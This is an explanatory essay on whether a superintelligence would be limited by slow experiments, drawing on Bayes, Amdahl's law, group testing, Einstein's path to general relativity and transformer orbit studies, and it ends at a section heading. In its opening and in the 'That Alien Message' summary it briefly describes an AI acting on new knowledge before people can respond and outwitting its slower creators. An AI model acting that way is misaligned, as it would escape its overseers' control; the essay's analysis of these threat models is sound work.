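# Data efficiency and the need for experiments: how fast an AI could learn about the physical and social world

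## What limits the speed of learning about the world

An artificial intelligence can learn about the world by reasoning over observations that people have already recorded, or by making new ones. It can reason at the speed of computers, but a new observation takes as long as the process being observed, which may be hours for a furnace, days for a cell culture or years for a patient's disease. Forecasts of what AI will do depend a good deal on how much a very capable system could learn from existing data alone, and how much it could speed up new observations. In some catastrophe scenarios, a superintelligence (an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all thinking tasks) works out new physics, chemistry or human psychology within days and acts on it before anyone responds. If the AI has to wait for experiments, the same scenarios take months or years, and people have time to notice.

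### Two positions

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares address this question in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues that superintelligence would lead to human extinction. They accept that a civilization of minds a thousand times faster than ours would not necessarily develop technology a thousand times faster, because it would sometimes have to wait for experimental results. But they expect this constraint to be much weaker than it looks, partly because Einstein, in their telling, reached general relativity from very little data, and partly because engineers already adapt when experiments are difficult. Software engineers tinker constantly because they can test changes easily, while the builders of a space probe, who can't, think hard beforehand and equip it with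 general-purpose instruments that they can control from Earth.

The Human Genome Project offers mixed evidence on how much research can speed up when people keep working on its bottlenecks. Its planners expected it to take fifteen years and cost $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and it mapped most of the genome in the last two years using better methods and equipment. The researchers were working much faster by the end, but the whole project still took thirteen years.

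*Thinkism*, a 2008 essay on Kevin Kelly's blog The Technium, is the classic statement of the opposite view. Kelly uses "thinkism" to mean the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He argues that nobody, however intelligent, could discover how the human body works by reading the existing literature and thinking about it, because the necessary data do not exist yet and experiments on living things take days, months or years to produce them. In his view, simulation does not remove the problem, because someone still has to check the simulated cell against a real cell, at the real cell's pace. Kelly expected AI to accelerate science, but he denied that much would happen the day after a smarter-than-human AI appeared.

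In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that new knowledge about people and organizations will probably require experiments on them, such as testing drugs or economic policies. Societies restrict how many such experiments anyone may run, which also slows learning.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, guesses that other factors will at first heavily limit what intelligence can achieve, and that AI will later find ways around many of them. He rejects both the view that powerful AI would transform the world almost instantly and the view that it would add little. He borrows an idea from economics: an air force that lacks planes gains little from more pilots, and a project that lacks data may likewise gain little from more intelligence. He therefore asks,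 field by field, how much greater intelligence would help and how soon.

### Substitutes for experiments

Yudkowsky and Soares do not leave their claim general. They list six ways in which thinking can replace an experiment or speed it up:

1. Think more about observations already on record, since they may contain the answer. Their example is AI that learns to pilot robots, sometimes purely in simulation.
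2. Find a faster test that is about as reliable.
3. Run many quick, less reliable tests in parallel and combine the results.
4. Run many complicated tests at once and accept tangled data, if untangling them costs less than running more tests.
5. Build something that experiments faster. Instead of ordering drugs one at a time from a laboratory, an AI might order a single bacterium that carries the genetic code for all of them, or one that takes instructions by radio and so removes the wait for human technicians.
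6. Skip the test. Take the ten best guesses and build a device that works whichever of them is true.

Apart from the bacteria, most of this is ordinary practice. Flu vaccine makers, for instance, put several strains into one shot because they cannot know which will spread. Each method works only under certain conditions. A faster test usually measures a proxy outcome, a quick result used in place of the slow one that matters, and it helps only to the extent that the two are correlated. Building for ten possibilities works only if the truth is among the ten and one device can suit them all. Rereading old observations works only if they contain the answer, a question that statistics can make fairly precise.

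### How much an observation can tell

A learner's prior is what it assumes or already knows before it sees new data. Suppose a chemist has a new compound and, from experience with similar ones, gives it a 20% chance of killing a bacterium, or odds of 1 to 4. The chemist's test comes out positive 80% of the time when a compound works and 10% of the time when it does not, so a positive result is eight times as probable if the compound works. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, the chemist multiplies the prior odds by that ratio and gets 8 to 4, or 2 to 1, which is a probability of about 67%. A second positive result, if its errors are independent of the first's, raises the odds to 16 to 1, or about 94%.

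Evidence in bits is the base-2 logarithm of that ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. Each positive result has a ratio of eight, or two to the third power, so it carries three bits. Bits from independent tests add up, so we can calculate how many tests a good prior saves. A chemist with no feel for the subject, who started at one chance in a thousand, would need about fourteen bits to become as confident as the experienced chemist. That would take five positive results, while the experienced chemist needed two. Knowledge replaces experiments here if it is right, but a confident prior that is wrong requires more tests.

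Averaging many cheap tests does not remove systematic error, which is error that repeats in every measurement. If an impurity in the chemist's sample kills the bacterium, every test on that sample will be positive for the same wrong reason, and a hundred repeats will be worth no more than the first test.

Some observations contain no information about the question being asked. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, by a pseudonymous computer scientist, gives a simple example. Someone says they have three siblings, the first male and the second female. No intelligence could tell from this whether the third is male or female, because the statement is equally probable either way. Hearing it a thousand times would not help, though a family photograph might. This is a problem of identifiability, which is whether the available kind of data could ever distinguish two hypotheses, however much of it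 there is. Amodei thinks particle physics is close to this position. Physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them, and he doubts that superintelligence would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. In biology, he says, the main problem is data quality. Large datasets exist, but few isolate one effect from the thousands of other things going on in a cell.

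Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill or accuracy. Today's AI systems are less sample-efficient than people on many tasks, though the comparison depends on what counts as data. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* points out that the assumptions built into a learner's design are also a form of knowledge. For years, the usual network for recognizing images examined a picture through a small sliding window. Because its designers had built this in, the network didn't have to learn from examples how to avoid certain mistakes when the picture shifted by a few pixels. A learner that seems to learn a lot from little data may be drawing on earlier data, on its designers' knowledge or, in the human case, on evolution. A superintelligence trained on the written record of science would likewise start with enormous prior knowledge, so the interesting question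 is what that record leaves unanswered.

### Three limits that are easy to confuse

People who say that AI lacks data can mean several things, and the remedies differ.

People who say that data limits learning may mean that the learner learns too little from the data it has. A better learning algorithm would fix this, and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), expects AI systems to find one once they take over AI research. He thinks an algorithm developed inside a data centre would probably work on tasks outside it too. His example is that the algorithm used to train a network on chess can also learn Go, although he grants that the trained chess network cannot simply switch to Go.

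Learning may be slow because the relevant data do not exist. Tom Reed argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that multiplying sample efficiency many times over will "get you nowhere if the sum of relevant data is 0". He asks how well AI would write code if the Internet had never existed, and he suspects that most tasks lack data in this way. People have written a lot about negotiating or running a company, for example, but have left hardly any record of the steps. Davidson replies that someone could collect the data. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, an AI would have about 300 years of experience of that job. This seems a good answer for work that people already do, if they and their employers agree to the recording. It does not help with a drug that nobody has taken, because its effects can't be recorded until someone takes it. Reed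 thinks that much of commerce has the same problem, because customers can't react to a new product until a company offers it.

People who say that data limits learning may also mean that an experiment could supply the data but takes time. Even a perfect learner would face this limit. Amodei writes that many experiments on cells and chemical reactions take days or weeks, animal experiments take months, and human trials take years or even decades. He adds that many experiments have to be done in sequence, each building on the one before.

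### Rounds, cycle time and thinking time

That last remark leads to a rough formula for how long an investigation takes:

total time ≈ (number of rounds × cycle time) + thinking time

A round is one batch of experiments whose results the investigator must see before designing the next batch. Cycle time is the calendar time a round takes, from design to usable result. Thinking time is the time spent reasoning between rounds. If a laboratory needs ten rounds of four weeks each and spends a week thinking after every round, the project lasts 50 weeks, 40 of them in experiments.

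How much would a faster thinker help? If thinking takes a share f of the project and becomes s times faster while everything else stays the same, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer designers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about programs that can be only partly sped up. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate it with a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback to and from the store. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the two hours to twelve minutes, but the hour in the store remains, so the trip takes 72 minutes and is 2.5 times faster. Travel corresponds to thinking in the formula, with f equal to 2/3 and s to 10. Even instant travel would make the trip only three times faster.

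In the 50-week laboratory, f is 0.2. Thinking 20 times faster saves nine and a half weeks, a speed-up of 1.235, and even infinitely fast thinking could not exceed 1.25. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in hardware design, uses the same figures to warn against inferring the speed of a whole project from the speed of one stage. The 20% share is an assumption in that paper too.

Karthik Duraisamy, who studies turbulence, applies the formula to whole fields in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*. He guesses that AI can address about 30% of what slows commercial aviation, which limits the speed-up to a factor of about 1.4, because someone still has to build prototypes, test them for thousands of hours and persuade regulators. For pure mathematics he guesses 90%, which allows a factor of ten. Mathematics may already have exceeded that. In October 2026 OpenAI published AI-generated results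 on 372 open problems, none of which required waiting for an experiment. The *Hindustan Times* (2026) reports that each result took, on average, computing power equal to about three hours of reasoning by the company's public models.

The formula's weakness is that it holds everything except thinking speed fixed, whereas a better thinker would run different experiments. If better design let the laboratory finish in two rounds instead of ten, with the same speedup in thinking, the project would take a little over eight weeks and be about six times faster. If a new instrument also cut each round from four weeks to one, the project would take just over two weeks. So Yudkowsky and Soares's case depends much less on how fast an AI thinks than on how many rounds it can avoid and how much it can shorten the rest. Kelly's case requires that neither the number of rounds nor their length fall very far.

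### Trading rounds for parallel tests

For some problems, the number of successive rounds of experiments can be greatly reduced. Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 bottles is contaminated, and that a test can detect the contaminant in a mixture of drops from many bottles but takes a week. An obvious method is to test a mixture from 500 bottles, wait a week to learn which half includes the contaminated one, and then divide that half in the same way. Ten tests are enough, because ten halvings can separate 1,024 bottles, but each test depends on the previous result, so the search takes ten weeks.

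A different design needs one week. The investigator numbers the bottles from 0 to 999 and writes each number in binary, as a string of ten zeros and ones. She then prepares ten pools. Pool 1 gets a drop from every bottle whose first digit is 1, pool 2 gets a drop from every bottle whose second digit is 1, and so on. She tests all ten pools at the same time. A positive pool means that the bad bottle has a 1 in that place, and a negative pool means it has a 0, so the ten results give its number in binary. If only pools 8 and 10 are positive, the number is 0000000101, which is bottle 5. This design uses the same number of tests as before but takes one round instead of ten.

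Statisticians call this group testing. It goes back to Robert Dorfman, who proposed in 1943 to pool soldiers' blood samples when screening for syphilis. The survey *Group Testing* (2019) deals mostly with designs like the second one, in which the investigator fixes every pool in advance and can run them in parallel. *Group Testing in Arbitrary Hypergraphs and Related Combinatorial Structures* (2023) collects bounds showing that the number of tests needed to guarantee an answer in one round grows almost with the square of the number of bad bottles, whereas the number needed for step-by-step testing grows roughly in proportion to it. Two rounds are enough to be about as efficient as testing step by step.

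The bottles are an easy case because the investigator could list every possibility before she began, and one kind of test could tell them all apart. A biologist who doesn't yet know what sort of cause she is looking for can't make such a list, and may need the first result to decide what to test next. Pooling also doesn't shorten the time each test takes. If the contaminant takes a week to show up, the search takes at least a week, however good the design.

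## Inferring gravity from few observations: the falling apple and general relativity

The best-known claim about how much a powerful mind could learn from very little data concerns general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in November 1915. Isaac Newton had described gravity as a force between masses that weakens with the square of the distance between them. In Einstein's theory, masses curve space and time, and falling bodies follow the straightest paths that the curvature allows. The two theories' predictions for Earth are so close that physicists first told them apart by observing Mercury and starlight passing near the Sun.

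### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) takes place in a world where the average IQ is 140 and people as brilliant as Einstein are common. One night the stars begin to flicker, one per second. After about a month and a half they have delivered about 4.2 million bits, which form a grid that resembles one frame of a film. Another frame arrives ten years later, and then another. From the first few frames people infer the geometry and much of the physics of the senders' world. Much later they conclude that they live in a simulation, and they outwit the senders, who think far more slowly. The story is an allegory in which the people represent an AI and the senders represent humanity.

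Turning to the real world, Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would invent general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple, "as a hypothesis—perhaps not the dominant hypothesis, compared to Newtonian mechanics". This is weaker than claiming that the AI would know the theory is true. He also accepts some limits: one more bit of data cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability, a repetitive message carries no more information than its compressed version, and a bit provides no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with.

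The first limit hardly matters here. Three frames from a 640-by-480 color webcam hold about 22 million bits before compression, while picking out one hypothesis from 100 million equally probable ones takes only about 27 bits. How well the frames can distinguish between theories of gravity depends on how many of those bits are more probable under one theory than under another.

The characters in the story depend on new observations more than its moral suggests. After years of work on the first grid, a whole civilization still has two incompatible models. In one, the grid is a projection from five dimensions, and in the other it is a cellular automaton, a pattern of cells that change by fixed rules. The first 128 bits of the second grid are enough to reject the automaton. The third grid forces a major revision of the physics, and the fourth adds little.

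### What the video contains

titotal, a pseudonymous writer with a PhD in computational physics, replied to Yudkowsky in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). He takes the claim to mean that the AI would give Newton's law a high probability after three frames, and would think general relativity fairly likely after one frame of an apple and one of grass. That is more than Yudkowsky wrote, and titotal admits that other readings are possible. But he sees no achievement in merely writing down the equations, which a monkey at a typewriter might do. He wants to know whether the AI could learn something it could use.

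He concedes that the first frames would reveal a lot. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, the markings near its middle move further than those near its edge, and some disappear on one side while new ones appear on the other. An AI could infer from this that it is looking at a solid, three-dimensional object. A third frame shows that the apple's speed is changing. After that, further frames soon add little, because an AI that already knows the apple accelerates at a constant rate learns almost nothing from the twenty-first frame.

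The video says much less about why the apple accelerates. Newton's law implies that two apples falling side by side attract each other, with a force

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

where G is 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ in standard units. For two apples of 0.1 kg, half a metre apart, this comes to about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons, so each accelerates towards the other at about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared. (titotal's figure for the acceleration is ten times too small, which does not affect his conclusion.) Alone in empty space, the apples would take about 30 hours to meet. During a half-second fall, each moves towards the other by about a thirtieth of the width of a hydrogen atom. By titotal's estimate a gentle breeze pushes an apple with 0.02 newtons, which is about seven billion times the attraction.

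Even footage from a perfect camera in still air would be misleading, because both apples fall towards the center of the Earth and so their paths converge slightly. Over half a second, this brings them closer by about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre, some 14,000 times as much as their mutual attraction does.

An AI that knew only the video would therefore have several possible explanations. The ground might pull on everything with a constant force, apples might carry some unseen property like electric charge, things might accelerate until something stops them, or the camera might be on a spaceship with its engines running. Newton's explanation requires a body outside the picture that is about 10²⁵ times as heavy as anything in it. titotal argues that Ockham's razor, the rule of preferring simpler explanations, counts heavily against this explanation.

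He probably goes too far here, because a mind that has thought of attraction between masses can easily suppose that a large mass lies below the frame. But it could not tell from the video whether that explanation was right.

One way to choose would be to check whether gravity weakens with height. Under an inverse-square law, rising by a height h reduces gravity by a fraction 2h/R, where R is the distance to the center of the Earth, about 6.4 million metres. For one metre that is about 3 parts in 10 million. Suppose the camera measures the acceleration to 1 part in 1,000 on each drop, with errors that are random and independent. Averaging N drops shrinks the error by the square root of N, so the AI needs

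N ≈ (10⁻³ / 3.1 × 10⁻⁷)² ≈ 10 million drops

just to bring the random error down to the size of the effect. At one drop every ten seconds, this takes more than three years and yields about 0.7 bits of evidence. Systematic error would spoil even that. If the lens magnified the top of the picture by one part in a million more than the bottom, it would create a false effect three times as large as the real one, and no number of drops would average it away.

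The change with height would not settle the law by itself either. An inverse-cube force from a center 1.5 times as far away would weaken by the same amount over a metre. General relativity would be even harder to infer, because its corrections to Newton near the Earth's surface are around one part in a billion, and an observer who has to estimate the strength of gravity from the same video would absorb them into that estimate.

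Experimenters get around such problems by building equipment that isolates one variable, which ordinary video of a falling apple does not do. titotal gives the example of Henry Cavendish, who measured the gravitational attraction between objects in a laboratory in the 1790s. Cavendish hung a rod with a small ball at each end from a thin wire, so that the rod could turn sideways but the Earth's pull could not turn it. He then placed lead balls of about 160 kg near the small ones, which made the force much larger than it is between apples, and enclosed the apparatus to keep out drafts.

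### Guessing the theory without testing it

In Yudkowsky's defense, commenters on his story pointed out that a video of a falling object records more than the object's motion. Small departures from constant acceleration might reveal the density of the air, and lens flare might reveal how the camera was built. One commenter suggested starting from light instead of gravity. An AI might guess the laws of electricity and magnetism from simple symmetries, notice that atoms would collapse under those laws, and move from there towards quantum mechanics and relativity. But others noted that a webcam reduces the spectrum of light to three numbers per pixel, which discards most of the information a physicist would want, and that its resolution may be too low to measure air resistance.

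Another reply is that there is no reason to treat Newton's theory as the default. A mind as familiar with curved spaces as we are with flat ones might find general relativity about as simple as Newton's theory, and an observed inverse-square law fits both. Yudkowsky's ideal reasoner uses Solomonoff induction, which no real computer could carry out in full. This method considers every program that could have produced the data and gives shorter programs more weight. The laws of physics might fit into a very short program, perhaps under a kilobyte, and three frames contain far more data than that.

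To reproduce the pictures from the laws of physics, the program must also specify a planet, an apple, a light source and a camera, which takes far more code than the laws do. A program that just moves a red shape down the screen would be much shorter. titotal illustrates this by asking readers to study two pictures, one of an apple and one of grass, and later revealing that both are computer graphics whose code contains neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. One can fairly answer that the artists copied real apples, which need chemistry and therefore a particular kind of physics. But to infer the physics this way, the AI would have to work out which possible universes produce apples, which would be very hard even for a superintelligence.

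The spaceship on titotal's list may be the best support for Yudkowsky's wording. Einstein's route to general relativity began with the idea that someone in a closed room cannot tell gravity from acceleration. An AI that seriously considered the spaceship, and had already explored the mathematics of curved spaces, could well arrive at general relativity as one hypothesis among many. But the same idea implies that a short video of a small room cannot show which hypothesis is right. So Yudkowsky's claim is plausible as worded, but the AI would have very little to act on.

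In *Einstein's Arrogance* (2007), Yudkowsky argues more boldly that Einstein's confidence in general relativity was less arrogant than it sounds. When a journalist asked what he would do if the 1919 eclipse observations contradicted his theory, Einstein replied that he would feel sorry for the good Lord, because the theory was correct. If there are 100 million possible theories, a thinker needs about 27 bits of evidence just to single out the right one for attention. It would be a strange coincidence if Einstein had enough evidence to think of general relativity but not enough to be confident in it. Since brains use evidence inefficiently, he probably had far more than he needed.

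In the comments, the economist Robin Hanson objected that most theorists believe their theories and are wrong, so Einstein may have reasoned as they did and been lucky. Yudkowsky replied in *Einstein's Speed* (2008) that the space of theories is too large for luck to explain Einstein's success, and that he succeeded several times in a row. Both points have some force. If a thousand theorists each pursue a different idea, one of them can be right by chance, so luck can account for roughly ten bits. The other 17 have to come from evidence. But with that much evidence, each theorist, including the one who turns out to be right, should give their idea only a one in a thousand chance of being true. Einstein's success therefore shows that he had a lot of evidence, but not necessarily enough to be sure.

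### What Einstein started from

Einstein knew far more than a webcam could show. He knew that all bodies fall equally fast, whatever they are made of. In Newton's theory this is a coincidence, because the mass that gravity pulls on happens to equal the mass that resists acceleration, but Einstein made it a principle. He also had his 1905 theory of special relativity, which grew out of the laws of electricity and magnetism and conflicted with a gravitational force that acts instantly at a distance. His friend Marcel Grossmann taught him the geometry of curved spaces that Bernhard Riemann and others developed in the nineteenth century. And he knew that any new theory had to conserve energy and reproduce Newton's results where gravity is weak.

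He also had one unexplained number. Mercury's orbit is an ellipse, and its perihelion, the point closest to the Sun, creeps forward by a little under 600 arcseconds per century. (An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree.) The pull of the other planets accounts for more than 500 of these. Astronomers put the remainder at 45, give or take 5. General relativity gives an advance per orbit, in radians, of

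6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

where M is the Sun's mass, c the speed of light, a half the length of the ellipse and e a measure of how stretched it is. For Mercury this comes to about a tenth of an arcsecond per orbit. Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, which makes 43 arcseconds.

In *Einstein's Speed*, Yudkowsky says Einstein inferred what the law of gravity should look like by induction from the kind of laws physics already had, using Mercury's orbit only at the end as a check. Yudkowsky adds that Einstein reasoned for several years without making any mistake that needed further experimental evidence to correct it. Smolin (2015), in *Lessons from Einstein's 1915 discovery of general relativity*, agrees that no experimental anomaly forced the theory on physicists, but credits physical insight, help from friends and a lot of pragmatic trial calculation. Einstein's notebooks and letters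 support Smolin's description and contain more mistakes than Yudkowsky's account suggests.

### The wrong versions

In 1911 Einstein predicted that starlight grazing the Sun would bend by 0.83 arcseconds. He reasoned that if gravity is like acceleration, light must fall as other things do. Johann Georg von Soldner had obtained almost the same figure from Newton's theory more than a century earlier. The full theory of 1915 doubles the predicted bending, to 1.75 arcseconds, because the curvature of space near the Sun adds an equal amount.

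Scholars call Einstein's intermediate theory the *Entwurf*, German for "draft". According to *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence* (Weinstein, 2022), Einstein wrote down an expression very close to the right one in 1912, but dropped it because he couldn't see how it would reduce to Newton's law for weak gravity. In 1913 he and Grossmann instead published the draft equations, which still gave the old, halved figure for the bending of light.

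That June, Einstein and his friend Michele Besso used the draft to calculate Mercury's motion. They got 1,821 arcseconds per century, more than three times Mercury's entire observed advance, and Einstein wrote "independently checked" beside it. They had made the Sun ten times too heavy, and since its mass is squared in the formula, the answer was a hundred times too large. Without that mistake, the draft gives 18, which is 5/12 of what general relativity gives. Janssen and Renn (2021), in *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury*, report that the two men looked for other effects that might supply the missing 25 or so. The effect of the Sun's rotation was much too weak and acted in the wrong direction. Einstein kept quiet about the 18 and went on working on the draft.

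Janssen and Renn think this was reasonable, since something else might have explained the rest. But Einstein made another, more damaging error when he checked whether the draft treated a rotating room as his principles required. He got a sign wrong, arrived at the answer he wanted, and didn't find the mistake until September 1915. He then returned to the expression he had abandoned in 1912, obtained Mercury's 43 arcseconds by November 18, and published the final equations a week later.

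This history supports part of Yudkowsky's view. No new observation corrected Einstein between 1912 and 1915, so a better mathematician with the same information might have saved most of those three years, and a superintelligence presumably would have. But old data helped to correct him. In a November 1915 letter to the physicist Arnold Sommerfeld, Einstein listed the wrong value for Mercury among his reasons for giving up the draft.

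The draft also counts against the argument of *Einstein's Arrogance*. In 1914, as an expedition prepared to measure the bending of light, Einstein wrote to a friend, "I no longer doubt the correctness of the whole system", whether or not the observation succeeded (quoted in Rüdiger, 2026, *Einstein and the Solar Eclipses*). That system was the draft, and it was wrong. He sounded as sure in 1914 as he did in 1919, so his confidence is poor evidence of how much he knew.

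### Waiting for an eclipse

The Sun's glare normally hides the stars near it, so astronomers had to photograph them during a total eclipse. They then compared these photographs with ones of the same stars taken at night. If the Sun bends light, the stars appear further from it during the eclipse, shifted by around a hundredth of a millimetre on the photographic plate.

Erwin Freundlich, a young astronomer in Berlin, first looked for the Sun's deflection of starlight in old data. Crispino and Paolantonio (2020), in *The first attempts to measure light deflection by the Sun*, describe how he obtained copies of plates that the Lick Observatory in California had taken during the eclipses of 1901, 1905 and 1908 to search for planets inside Mercury's orbit. The plates were good for that search and showed hundreds of stars, but the exposures were short, the fields small and the Sun off-center, so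 Freundlich could conclude nothing about deflection from them. Charles Perrine, who had taken the plates, had warned him of this.

New data depended on eclipses, the weather and politics. Perrine took cameras to Brazil for the eclipse of October 1912, but it rained for more than four days. Freundlich set out for Crimea to observe the eclipse of August 21, 1914, but the First World War broke out first and Russia interned him. Perrine's team photographed that eclipse from Crimea through cloud and could not measure any stars. Clouds also prevented the Lick astronomers in Ukraine from making their measurements. An American attempt in 1918 produced no formal result.

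Two British expeditions succeeded on May 29, 1919, one at Sobral in Brazil and one on the island of Príncipe off West Africa. They set out to distinguish between no bending, the half value of about 0.87 arcseconds, and Einstein's 1.75. The table gives their results in arcseconds, with the standard deviations that Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody (2020) calculate in *The 1919 eclipse results that verified General Relativity and their later detractors*. The last column comes from a 1979 re-measurement of the surviving plates, which Crispino and Kennefick (2019) discuss in *100 years of the first experimental test of General Relativity*.

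| Telescope | 1919 result | 1979 re-measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Sobral, 4-inch | 1.98 ± 0.18 | 1.90 ± 0.11 |
| Príncipe, astrograph | 1.61 ± 0.45 | plates lost |
| Sobral, astrograph | 0.93 or 1.52 | 1.55 ± 0.34 |

If errors follow the usual bell curve, the 4-inch result is about 80 million times as probable under Einstein's value as under the half value, which amounts to 26 bits of evidence. The Príncipe result, from two usable plates taken through cloud, provides about two bits. But the 26-bit figure holds only if nothing was wrong with the telescope. If one expedition in a hundred had a hidden fault that could shift its result by an arcsecond or so, the 4-inch result would provide only seven or eight bits.

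That was a real worry, because the other telescope at Sobral lost focus during the eclipse. Its plates gave 0.93 arcseconds if the magnification had also changed and 1.52 if the magnification had stayed the same. Frank Dyson, the Astronomer Royal, gave them no weight. In 1980 the philosophers John Earman and Clark Glymour argued that these plates were about as good as those from Príncipe, and that the British had discarded inconvenient data. Yudkowsky repeats a version of this criticism, writing that the measurement favored Einstein essentially by luck. Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody answer that Earman and Glymour treated the scatter among the plates as the total error, leaving out systematic error. They recombined all three sets of data in several ways and always got a value slightly above Einstein's.

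In 1979, astronomers at Greenwich used a modern measuring machine and software to get a usable answer from the plates that Dyson had rejected, and it agreed with Einstein. Better analysis recovered information that had been in the plates for sixty years. By the same calculation as before, this result provides between two and three bits, less than the good telescope had provided in a few minutes.

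Repeating the test took years as well. In September 1922 clouds ruined a German and Dutch expedition to Christmas Island, while the Lick astronomers had perfect weather in Australia and measured values of 1.6 and 1.8. According to Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody, Dyson accepted only then that no hidden systematic error had spoiled the 1919 results. Freundlich got his first clear eclipse in 1929, fifteen years after his first attempt. He measured a value 30% too high and defended it for the rest of his life.

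### Did the wait matter?

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* uses this history to argue that intelligence can make up for slow experiments. It says that eight years passed before anyone tested Einstein's theory on new data, but that the delay didn't block any real scientific progress because careful thinkers already knew from Mercury's orbit that the theory was right.

The eight years are counted from 1911, before the theory that passed the test existed. Einstein completed that theory in November 1915, three and a half years before the eclipse. As Crispino and Paolantonio point out, a successful measurement in 1912 or 1914 would have contradicted his prediction at the time, but it would also have been useful. In 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström proposed a simpler theory of gravity in which light does not bend, and Weinstein notes that nobody could choose between it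 and Einstein's draft theory on empirical grounds. A reading near 1.75 arcseconds would have counted against both and shown Einstein that his theory predicted only half of the bending. He might have explained the result away, as he did with Mercury, but it is hard to claim that the lack of a measurement did not hold him back while he was working on the wrong equations.

The supplement is better supported on the period after 1915, when theorists could work on general relativity without eclipse observations. Karl Schwarzschild published an exact solution of Einstein's equations in January 1916, and the Dutch astronomer Willem de Sitter was explaining the theory to English readers that same year.

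Whether they already had good reason to believe the theory depends on how much weight Mercury deserved. The supplement is right that old data can confirm a new theory, and this theory had no adjustable numbers that Einstein could have tuned to fit. Mercury's orbit was overwhelming evidence for general relativity over Newton's theory with nothing added. But according to Smolin, most astronomers expected an undiscovered planet or better calculations to explain the discrepancy. If such a cause could have produced any advance between 0 and 100 arcseconds with equal probability, the observed 45 ± 5 is only about seven times as probable under general relativity as under that alternative, which is roughly three bits of evidence. Einstein had also dropped an earlier theory partly because it failed on Mercury, so the later success is slightly less impressive than a fresh prediction. It was therefore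 reasonable for physicists who already found the theory compelling to be convinced, and for others to wait for the eclipse.

The supplement also suggests faster tests, such as looking for the effects of black holes through better telescopes, or comparing clocks on satellites. The clock comparison would take less than a day, not counting the time needed to develop sufficiently accurate clocks and rockets able to put them into orbit. Nobody had either in 1915. A superintelligence might develop them much sooner than people did, but that would take many rounds of engineering experiments and save only one round of astronomical observations.

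Einstein's later career suggests that his earlier success owed a lot to the particular knowledge he started from. From about 1920 until his death in 1955, he looked for a single theory that would cover both gravity and electromagnetism. He tried extra dimensions and more general geometries, and none of them worked. Smolin thinks Einstein failed because he had no new physical principle this time and relied on mathematical beauty instead. His intelligence and his taste in theories were not enough without something to work from like the fact that all bodies fall at the same rate.

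For general relativity, a strong prior replaced most of the search. Einstein did not have to measure gravity at many distances and fit equations to the results, and a better reasoner could have finished about three years earlier using the same facts. But much of that prior came from experiments and observations of falling bodies, electricity, light and planets. An AI trained on the scientific literature has all of these results, while the AI with the webcam has none. Some researchers have proposed giving an AI only what physicists knew before Einstein, to see whether it finds the theory. Even an AI that found it would have had to wait for the eclipse that tested it.

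## AI models set to discover physical laws

An AI that has read physics textbooks can recite the law of gravity, so asking it about gravity does not show whether it could have discovered the law. Researchers therefore either train a small model only on raw observations or put a large language model (an AI system trained mainly on text) into a simulated world with invented laws.

### Learning from orbits alone

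In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated ten million solar systems and recorded each as a list of positions at regular intervals. They trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, to predict the next position. Its predictions were almost perfect, even for solar systems it had not seen. Johannes Kepler had reached a similar stage in the early 1600s, when he could predict a planet's position from the shape of its orbit but could not explain why it moved that way.

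To test whether the network had learned Newton's law of gravitation, the team trained it a little further to output the force on each planet. They searched for the formula that best matched its outputs. The best match was different in each of five samples, and none of the formulas resembled Newton's inverse-square law. In one sample the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is one of the masses. Three of the five formulas didn't include distance. When the team gave a model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law.

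The data may explain part of this failure. All bodies fall equally fast, so a light planet and a heavy one follow nearly the same path around the same sun, and the simulation left out the planets' small pulls on one another. This makes it almost impossible to work out a planet's mass, which Newton's formula requires, from its orbit. But every observation contained the distance to the sun, and the network still didn't use it consistently.

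Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the problem to the network's design. The original network's designers had cut each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval an arbitrary label instead of a number, so the network had to learn from examples which intervals were neighbors. After training on 20 billion of these labels, it had learned this only roughly. In its internal coding, a circular orbit broke up into four fuzzy clouds. A network will struggle to find a law that depends on distance if it can't tell how far apart two points are.

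Liu and colleagues then fed in plain numbers and added noise during training, so that the network learned to recover from small errors. This produced a better Kepler, but still no Newton. A network that could see the last 100 positions encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost exactly, and the force less well. A network that could see only the last two positions did the opposite. Two positions are enough because of how Newtonian motion works over a short time step:

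next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The acceleration is the only unknown, so a network restricted in this way has to compute something equivalent to the force. It learned Newtonian forces, but only after people who already knew the answer had prevented it from fitting ellipses. The ellipse-fitting network made better long-range predictions, because a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise, so training only for prediction did not favor learning forces. These limits come from the model and its training goal, and more orbits of the same kind would probably not have removed them.

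### Sixteen rounds in an invented world

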